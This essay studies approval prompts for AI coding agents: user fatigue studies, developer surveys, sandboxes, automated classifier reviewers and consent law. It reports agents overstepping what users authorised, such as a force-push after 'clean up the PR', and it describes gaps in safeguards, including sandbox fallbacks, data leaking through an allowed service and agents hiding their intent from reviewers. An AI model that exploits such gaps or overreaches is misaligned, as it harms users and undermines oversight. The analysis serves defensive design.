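The number of prompts accounts for little of the 46-point gap. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so leaving out the later prompts would narrow the gap by just three or four points.

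Yan's screened group partly tests whether the share of harmful requests affects how people respond. It saw fewer prompts than the group asked about everything, and 70% of its prompts were overreach, compared with 39% in the other group. An ideal reviewer who knew this would have refused more readily. The screened group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with eight, but blocked no more overreach. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and ten prompts give people little chance to learn how common overreach is.

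Both shares are also far higher than a real user would see. Neither study compared a session where a third of the requests were harmful with one where only one in 50 was. Research on mammograms and other visual searches suggests this difference would matter a great deal, so rarity remains a plausible explanation for much of the gap.

The content and wording of a request can make a large difference to how people respond. In Yan's study, the same 34 people refused one overreach action 12% of the time and another 79% of the time, with the number of prompts and the share of overreach unchanged. That gap could reflect the actions themselves as well as their descriptions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* provides better evidence because it gave different groups of volunteers different versions of an approval prompt. People approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included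 more information. Most people can judge a sentence about reading private messages more easily than a shell command. It is less certain that Anthropic's testers had trouble judging shell commands, since they worked with software for a living and the commands were supposed to be obvious.

Differences in imagined stakes might explain the gap, since neither study had real ones. People can easily picture an assistant reading their own messages, but it is hard to care about a research vendor's files.

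People also understood their task differently, which may matter as much as any of the other differences. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new employee. Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and they had to answer prompts to finish it. In the earlier experiments on interrupted tasks, competing work made people disregard far more warnings.

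The two studies therefore nearly rule out session length as the main explanation, but they can't separate the effects of rarity, wording, competing work and the kind of people involved. A programmer using an agent at work is closer to Anthropic's testers on most of these points. One large difference is that the programmer's own files are at risk, and no experiment so far has shown how much that helps.

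### What developers say they do

Most of what researchers know about how people respond to individual prompts in real work comes from asking them. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some said they looked at only one part of the request, usually the name of the file or the command.

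About three-quarters of them said they looked harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention if dangerous requests look dangerous. It would have helped with a request to delete a database, but not with `cargo build` or a file called `report.csv`, which look harmless.

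A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. In interviews with 18 other practitioners, one said that after many similar requests they had "stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and rely on testing the result. However, one interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Respondents probably overstated how careful they were in these answers. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the fewer than half who said they read the requests carefully. People also tend to forget the prompts they dismissed without thinking, which are the ones that matter here.

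A larger survey suggests that careful developers don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

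About half of these developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of that group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent could read a password and send it somewhere but still deliver code that looks perfect.

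Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems, or access to secrets and private data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse risky requests.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, because someone who gives an agent a lot of freedom will probably see more go wrong, and the question covered fairly ordinary problems, such as passwords written into generated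 code. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts.

Developers who let agents work more independently also tended to approve more of the remaining requests without close review, so they did not seem to compensate for giving agents more freedom. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people, reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. The developers reported their own behavior, and these volunteers were not a representative sample, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.

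### From approving to interrupting

People may change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code usage found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

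On a hopeful reading, experienced users have stopped answering every request and now supervise better, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Some of the increase may not reflect better supervision, though. A user who sees prompts can stop the agent by pressing "no", but one who has turned them off has to interrupt it. People who had bad experiences may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

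Data from outside Anthropic confirm that users are not passive. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions that developers chose to make public, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Far more often, they let it finish and then objected. About 46% of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

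People who approve nearly every prompt still seem to find plenty to object to in the results, so general indifference probably doesn't explain the high approval rates. They appear to judge an agent mostly by what it produces, which they can see and care about.

Objecting afterwards is too late if the action can't be undone. Interrupting is only a little better, because the user has to notice the problem while the agent is still working. In *SWE-chat*, half of Claude Code's turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, and a command that deletes a folder can finish in a fraction of a second.

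People also seem to interrupt mostly for reasons other than danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands are presumably much rarer than misunderstandings, so the lower figure isn't a sign of negligence. But a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is only weak evidence that experienced users catch more dangers.

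### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that a slower and more worrying decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer", happens over months or years.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that when industrial automation takes over routine work, operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, yet they still have to handle the rare, difficult cases that the machine can't. One argument that builds on her observation is that developers who use coding agents and stop writing code will gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad command.

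Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on human reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and companies count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents whose requests are easy to approve, and users will then scrutinise the requests even less.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on research into older forms of automation, studies of people who relied too heavily on chatbots, and interviews in which developers described shortcuts such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan said. It also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These sources make it plausible that people lose skills they stop using. But writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from supervising an agent, and none of the cited work tracked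 whether people's judgment gets worse as they approve agents' actions. The claim that it does is an inference, and so is the feedback loop, which the paper calls "potential".

One objection to worries about approval fatigue is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a long series of actions and authorising each one. That is a good reason to think approving actions is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with practice. Some may get better as they learn which mistakes their agent tends to make.

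The argument also combines two causes that call for different remedies. Approving requests all day may make people less attentive, while handing over the work may make them lose expertise. A developer who approved every command but still wrote half the code would mainly risk becoming less attentive, whereas one who turned off all prompts and never wrote code again would mainly risk losing expertise.

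An experiment could distinguish lost skill from tired attention. Researchers could have one group of developers use an agent every day for six months, while another group worked without one for one day a week. Both groups would then take a week's holiday, which should restore most of their attention, before reviewing a few dangerous commands. If the developers who had kept practising caught more of the commands, the likely reason would be that the others had lost skill, which fewer prompts or more breaks would not restore.

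## Ways to ask less often: sandboxes, standing rules, plan approval and automated reviewers

An agent can interrupt its user less often if the user makes a broader decision in advance, such as what the agent can access, which kinds of action it may take, which plan it will follow or what will review its requests. That decision can count as consent to the actions it covers only if the user had some idea what those actions would be.

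### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, so nobody has to work out beforehand what the command will do. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model has misunderstood its task or is following planted instructions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

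In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can normally read files, but can write only in the project folder and a few other places, and connect only to addresses the user has allowed. The limits also apply to any program a command starts, which solves much of the problem with `cargo build`. A malicious build script could still read the programmer's private key, but it couldn't send the key to an unapproved address or change the settings that load whenever a new command line opens.

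With a sandbox, the user consents to a boundary instead of each command. Most people can say which folder they are willing to expose, even if they can't read shell code. But their consent covers everything inside the boundary, so the agent can still ruin the project's own files.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would cut the 90 prompts in the earlier two-hour example to about 14. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the drop, and fewer prompts don't by themselves mean less harm. The better argument for the sandbox's safety is that its limits work equally well no matter how many commands have run.

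Those limits depend on the settings. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and any connected MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and if a standing rule allows that command, the retry runs without a prompt. A user could therefore think a command is sandboxed when it isn't. Stricter settings close several of these gaps, but someone has to know about them.

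A correctly configured sandbox can still fail because of the connections it allows. Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, through a service the product needed to work. The company fixed the flaw and concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do through it. For example, a user who allows a file-sharing site so that the agent can download one document also allows uploads.

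Cowork's users are less likely to be programmers, so Anthropic didn't want them to have to judge exceptions to the boundary. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects. One setting lets the agent read and write files there but not delete them. This approach follows the security principle of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access it needs. An international report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lists both least privilege and human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

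### Standing rules

Software can enforce a standing rule very reliably because it only has to compare a request with a pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule allowing an agent to read one folder needs no interpretation, whereas a model can only guess whether some other file is relevant to the task. Rules that forbid actions are especially dependable. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a deny rule in Claude Code holds in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all prompts.

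Rules that allow actions cause more trouble, because people usually choose "always allow" when they want to get on with a task, and the extra access remains after they finish it. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow permissions again.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. These are probably shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who had written a rule had written one that let nearly anything run.

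Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who use Codex similarly allowed every command beginning with `python`.

A standing rule is hard to regard as consent to everything it allows. Suppose a programmer chooses "always allow" for `python` when the agent wants to run a script that renames photographs. The programmer has thought about renaming photographs, but the rule will also cover scripts that nobody has written yet. A manager who signs routine letters unread has a better idea of what they are approving, because they know what a routine letter looks like.

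A rule for `cargo test` comes closer to a decision about a kind of action, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules like it. But narrow rules take more foresight to write, and in Yan's study the people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. Having a model write the rules doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules missed 29% of the needed constraints.

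### Plan approval

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and then writes a plan. It normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan, which the user can rewrite first.

Users reject plans far more often than single requests. They probably look harder at a plan because it appears once per task, when they are waiting for it, and describes in ordinary language something they care about. Plan approval comes fairly close to meeting Richards and Hartzog's conditions for valid digital consent, except that a plan seldom makes the possible harms vivid. For example, an agent that intends to "update the customer table" probably won't mention what happens if it updates the wrong table.

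A user who approves a plan in Claude Code also chooses how the software will check the later steps. One option hands those checks to an automated reviewer, and another keeps a prompt for each edit. A user who has studied the plan may give little thought to that choice. Users can also easily approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches modes, approves the plan when pressed while the approval prompt is open.

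Once work begins, the chosen mode determines which actions can run. Anthropic's description of plan mode mentions no check that each action matches the plan, so the plan seems to guide the model but not restrict it. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, relies more on the plan. Since November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a user can approve a plan and let the agent complete the workflow "within those approved boundaries" without asking again. The notes don't explain how the software enforces those boundaries.

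Software could easily enforce some parts of a plan. If the plan is to email the June totals to an auditor, it could permit one message to one address and require a new approval for anything else. Checking that the attachment contained only totals would be much harder. And, as in the earlier invoice example, whoever writes the plan can't anticipate instructions that the agent finds later.

### Learned permissions

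Another approach is to predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built an assistant that decides whether an agent may share a piece of personal data with a tool. They asked 205 people about imaginary tasks, such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each piece of data, people could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always.

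The assistant's language model receives the user's earlier decisions, along with their age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. It also receives predictions based on people who made similar choices, much as a shopping site recommends products.

| Earlier decisions available | Correct predictions | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
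| From 1–4 tasks | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| From 4–16 tasks | 85.1% | 15.2% |

People agreed to share in 69.3% of the decisions in the test data, so a program that always answered "share" would have been more accurate than the assistant was without any history. But it would also have been wrong every time someone refused, so the last column matters more than accuracy.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting the assistant decide only when it is confident and asking the user otherwise. At one such setting, the assistant decided 25.9% of requests and got 94.4% of those right. Out of 100 requests, it would get one or two wrong and still leave the user with 74 prompts, a much smaller reduction than the sandbox achieves.

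The assistant did worst on payment details, where mistakes matter most. It was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused to share details that people would have shared, though it predicted decisions about fitness goals perfectly. The test was also easier than real use because it included only "always" answers, whether to share or refuse. It left out answers that required the assistant to ask again, which people had chosen more than half the time, evidently because they thought many of these decisions depended on circumstances.

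An accurate prediction can still reproduce the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task required some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. An assistant trained on real approvals would also learn from whatever the user clicked when tired or busy. A correct guess about what someone would have decided still isn't that person's decision, although it may be a good reason not to bother them about a fitness goal.

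### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's *auto mode*, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most approval prompts with review by a second model, called a classifier. Anthropic says that file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip this review, since the programmer can inspect and reverse edits later. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as a rule allowing all Python code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

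The classifier reviews most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the other material because it might contain planted instructions.

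The classifier then checks what the action would do, whether it breaks any of more than 20 rules about things like mass deletion and sending data outside, and whether the user authorized it. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

This gives the classifier some of the context that an ordinary prompt leaves out. In the earlier invoice example, if the agent had used a command to copy the raw rows, the classifier would receive both that command and the instruction to send "summary totals only". It might still miss the conflict between them.

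When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually without a prompt to the user. It then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Users can also write rules that always force a prompt. Auto mode also reduces clarifying questions, because it encourages the agent to keep working.

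### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the overreach cases, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

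These rates reflect a choice about how much interruption to accept. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, and if that is "block", it reviews the action more carefully. The quick judgment alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In a session of 300 ordinary actions, that would mean about 25 mistaken blocks instead of one.

The classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, but most of its blocks would still be mistaken if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would wrongly block about five actions for each dangerous one it stopped. People would probably start ignoring prompts that were wrong this often. Mistakes do much less harm when the classifier blocks an agent instead of prompting a person, because the agent can try another route.

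In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers, who had refused only 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, or about half a percentage point. Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the reviewer missed (5%) than those it blocked (about 15%).

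Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval.

This comparison has a selection problem, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions among 10,000, and the systems flagged all 24. If they also flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode, 2.4% of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful. If they flagged only 357 harmless sessions with manual approval, the share would be 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Manual sessions may also have included more work in which serious harm is possible, because Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The sessions came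 only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded the harm. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with the reviewer off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so it's unclear from these tests how much the reviewer contributed. Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

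### OpenAI's reviewer, and auto mode beyond coding

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. It depends more on the sandbox, because it reviews an action only when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox or a tool would otherwise require approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

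In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreach. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 83% on real overreach, because the companies used different cases and artificial ones may be easier to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

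The two companies disagree about what information an automated reviewer should receive. OpenAI's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts. Anthropic found that adding such material made its classifier worse at recognising overreach. Without it, though, the classifier can't always distinguish a file or job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

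On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans the following week. The safety data it had published in August was specifically for Claude Code. Coding mistakes are fairly easy to undo, because programmers usually keep old versions of their files. An assistant that handles email and calendars takes more irreversible actions, and the user may have authorized them only in a casual remark. The coding results give reason to expect auto mode's reviewer to help with email and calendars, but they don't establish how often it will be wrong.

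### When an earlier remark passes for consent

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier missed an agent's overreach, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent used a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier changes. The user had said nothing about overwriting that record.

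An agent has to infer some permissions, because one that accepted only literal permission would be useless. Running the tests, for example, is an ordinary, low-risk step in fixing a login page. The classifier's error was to infer permission in the same way for an action with much larger consequences. Vague instructions should make this error more likely. The AmPermBench benchmark tests permission systems on such ambiguous tasks.

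One remedy would be to require more explicit permission for actions with greater consequences. "Clean up the PR" could authorize fixing a typo, but a force-push would need an instruction that named it. An earlier approval would cover only the same kind of action on the same target. Anthropic already tells the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized, and says the drawbacks of its attempts to correct the remaining errors by changing the instructions outweighed the benefits. A stricter rule would also bring back some prompts, but only for actions the software had already identified as dangerous, where asking is most worthwhile.

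A colleague told to "clean up the PR" might have made the same mistake, but a classifier that interprets instructions too broadly affects everyone who uses it.

### Agreeing to a policy and agreeing to its decisions

Someone who turns on auto mode has agreed to let a reviewer apply a policy, but it is less clear whether this means they have agreed to each action the reviewer allows.

A user who understood the policy in outline has probably consented to the actions it really permits, even though software checks each one. That consent doesn't cover actions the reviewer wrongly allows. A patient who accepts that a surgeon may make a mistake has accepted a risk, but hasn't consented to the mistake. Similarly, a user who knows that the reviewer misses some overreach hasn't consented to a force-push it should have blocked, because the policy the user agreed to forbids it.

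This argument assumes that the user chose the arrangement. Auto mode is now the default for ordinary interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, and Anthropic introduces it with a one-time notice in the terminal. Someone who sees the notice and starts working has at most acknowledged the policy. They can print the full list of rules and change them, but few people are likely to. A user who reads what the mode blocks and then turns it on has made much more of a choice.

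The reviewer can also change while the written policy stays the same. Anthropic ran the classifier on one model in March and now uses a newer one by default, so the same rules may produce different decisions. Users who consent to a policy therefore also have to place some trust in whoever maintains the reviewer.

The reviewer can also block actions that the user has approved. If OpenAI's reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Auto mode won't send secrets to outside parties even if the user agrees, although the user can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Such limits make sense when the harm would fall on an employer or a customer, because the user can't consent on their behalf.

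### Which of a day's actions still merit a prompt

Anthropic grades harm on a scale from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. A single number is convenient for measuring safety, but a designer choosing between an approval prompt and another safeguard needs to consider reversibility, stakes and effects on other people separately. The table sorts 300 invented actions from one day of an agent's work for a programmer at a small company.

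| Action | Times | Can anyone undo it? | Stakes | Other people affected | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search project files | 130 | Nothing to undo | Low | None | Run |
| Run tests | 70 | Mostly | Low | None | Run in the sandbox |
| Edit project files | 60 | Yes | Low | None yet | Run, review afterwards |
| Open web pages | 15 | Not if data leaks | Usually low | Seldom any | Automated reviewer |
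| Upload work to the programmer's own branch | 14 | Yes | Low | Few | Automated reviewer |
| Install packages the project already lists | 4 | Mostly | Moderate | None | Sandbox and automated reviewer |
| Email a customer | 3 | No | Moderate | The customer | Prompt |
| Overwrite a branch that colleagues share | 1 | Sometimes | High | Colleagues | Prompt |
| Pay a new supplier | 1 | Seldom | High | The company | Prompt |
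| Delete rows from the live customer database | 1 | Only from a backup | High | Customers | Prompt |
| Send stored passwords to an unknown address | 1 | No | Severe | Anyone whose accounts they open | Refuse |

Six of the 300 actions lead to a prompt. Volunteers needed 33 seconds per prompt with the interface organised by consequence. At that rate, answering six prompts would take a little over three minutes, compared with two and three-quarter hours for all 300.

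The case for a prompt is strongest when an action is hard to undo and could also do serious harm or affect someone who has had no say. None of these three factors is enough alone. A web search can't be taken back, but it rarely matters. An edit to the billing code could do serious harm, but the programmer can reverse it before the company starts using it. Uploading work to a personal branch may affect a colleague who is following along, but only slightly.

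The user's instructions can move an action to a different row. If the programmer has dictated an email and named the customer, they have already authorized sending it and don't need another prompt. A monthly payment to a familiar supplier could run under a standing rule with a maximum amount. Designers can also make some of the six prompts unnecessary by making actions easier to undo, for example by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it or moving deleted rows to a recoverable archive.

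No prompt appears for the passwords, because "yes" is almost never the right answer and a tired user might give it anyway.

The sorting fails if the software misjudges what an action does. If the project's tests connect to the live database, running them could be as dangerous as deleting customer records, yet the table would let all 70 runs through. A sandbox that blocked the database's address would keep the tests from reaching it, even if nobody had noticed the danger.

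## What law and ethics make of an unread approval

Suppose a programmer clicks "allow" without reading, and the agent deletes the only copy of a client's records. The client will probably blame the programmer's company, the company may blame the programmer, and the programmer may blame the agent's maker. How much the click counts depends partly on which law applies. US contract law and EU data protection law have both dealt with unread clicks for years, but they start from different premises.

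### Fair notice in contract law

American courts generally hold people to terms they had a fair chance to read. They ask whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice and whether the person then did something a reasonable observer would take as agreement.

Spencer Meyer, the plaintiff in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), had signed up for Uber on a phone. A line below the registration button stated that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms of service, and linked to them. Meyer said he hadn't noticed the link or read the terms. A federal appeals court in New York still found that he had agreed to a clause sending disputes to private arbitration, because the screen was uncluttered and a reasonably prudent smartphone user would have seen the notice.

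But the same court had refused to enforce an arbitration clause in *Specht v. Netscape* (2002). People could download Netscape's free software without seeing the licence terms, which included the clause and were further down the page than the "Download" button.

By this standard, a prompt that shows a clear command above two buttons gives good notice of the command but much worse notice of effects that don't appear on the screen. Netscape's users could have found the terms by scrolling down, but a programmer can't learn what `cargo build` will do by scrolling through the prompt.

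An approval prompt isn't usually a contract term, so these cases apply to it only by analogy. They apply more directly to terms of service that make users responsible for whatever their agent does, but courts can still refuse to enforce such terms if they are grossly unfair. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, also excludes a term from a standard form if the company had reason to believe the customer would have rejected it had they known about it. This resembles the case of the manager who unknowingly signs a letter doubling an assistant's salary.

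Third parties may be able to hold a user to an agent's actions whether or not the agent asked for approval. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If an agent buys the wrong annual subscription, the seller may have a binding contract. Whether the user can recover the money from the agent's maker is a separate question. The Act was written in 1999 with much simpler programs in mind.

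### Consent in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stricter standard. When a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear affirmative act. The company must be able to prove it got consent.

In the 2019 *Planet49* case, the EU's highest court ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent. One of its reasons was that the person might not have read the text beside the box, or even seen the box.

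The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) name "click fatigue" as a threat to consent. The warning carried over from guidelines published in 2018, according to Global Compliance News (2020).

Neither the GDPR nor contract law requires proof that a person read the text. Under both, valid consent depends mainly on how the company asked for it. The GDPR sets stricter requirements for the request and puts the burden of proof on the company, but it covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to most shell commands.

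### What happened with cookie banners

Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to allow small files that can track them, have been the largest test of the strict standard. Before the GDPR, Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool (*Trained to accept?*, 2010). The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary lowered acceptance. The researchers concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to accept blindly.

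Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors. In one, visitors saw a list of cookie categories or outside companies, with every box already ticked for some visitors and the optional boxes empty for others. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the optional boxes were empty. A visitor who pressed "submit" just to clear the screen would have accepted either everything or nothing optional, depending on which default the designer had chosen.

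The notice's position also mattered. About 37% of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom-left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. Most visitors to this site stayed for less than ten seconds, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people are willing to accept cookies, because ticking boxes takes effort. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) used a browser extension to show Americans different banners during a week of ordinary browsing. When accepting and rejecting were equally easy, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time. Hiding "reject all" behind another click cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, while changing the colours or the order of the buttons had little effect. The participants had agreed to install a research extension, so they may have been more relaxed about tracking than most people.

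Lin also tested whether showing banners more often changed people's choices. Half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other half at most once an hour. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against fatigue over a week, but everyone in the study had probably been dismissing banners for years.

People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each banner, which Lin valued at about $4 a week per person if every site they visited showed one. Making one choice in the browser for every site would leave people $3.70 a week better off than the best possible banners would. Lin's best banner would treat closing it as acceptance, because most people in the study preferred to accept. Yet 52.2% of them thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies. Such a default could give many people the result they want without getting their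 permission, which the GDPR requires.

### Reforming the banners

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included changes to reduce repeated consent requests. The Commission's aim was to "limit consent fatigue" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), websites would have had to let people refuse with one click, then wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. People could also have given or refused consent through an automatic signal, such as a browser setting. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported the aim of tackling consent fatigue by law and gave automatic signals as an example.

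The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to a weaker version on October 21, 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council removed the browser signal and shortened the wait after a refusal to four months. The Council also listed six purposes for which websites would not need consent, including measuring how many people see an ad matched only to the page. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan because they feared it would harm European businesses. Germany also voted against the Council's text, and had wanted a wait of only three months.

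None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the Council.

These proposals resemble ways of reducing an agent's prompts. The browser signal is a standing rule, and the exempt purposes are like harmless commands that run without approval. The waiting period has no common counterpart in agents, although one would be useful. A user who refuses to let an agent read their messages shouldn't be asked again ten minutes later for a different reason.

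### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with people who supervise machines. Article 14 requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. This bias can affect someone who isn't tired or habituated. They may read a request carefully, feel uneasy, and still approve it because they assume the agent is more likely to be right.

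When certain systems identify someone remotely, such as by their face, at least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

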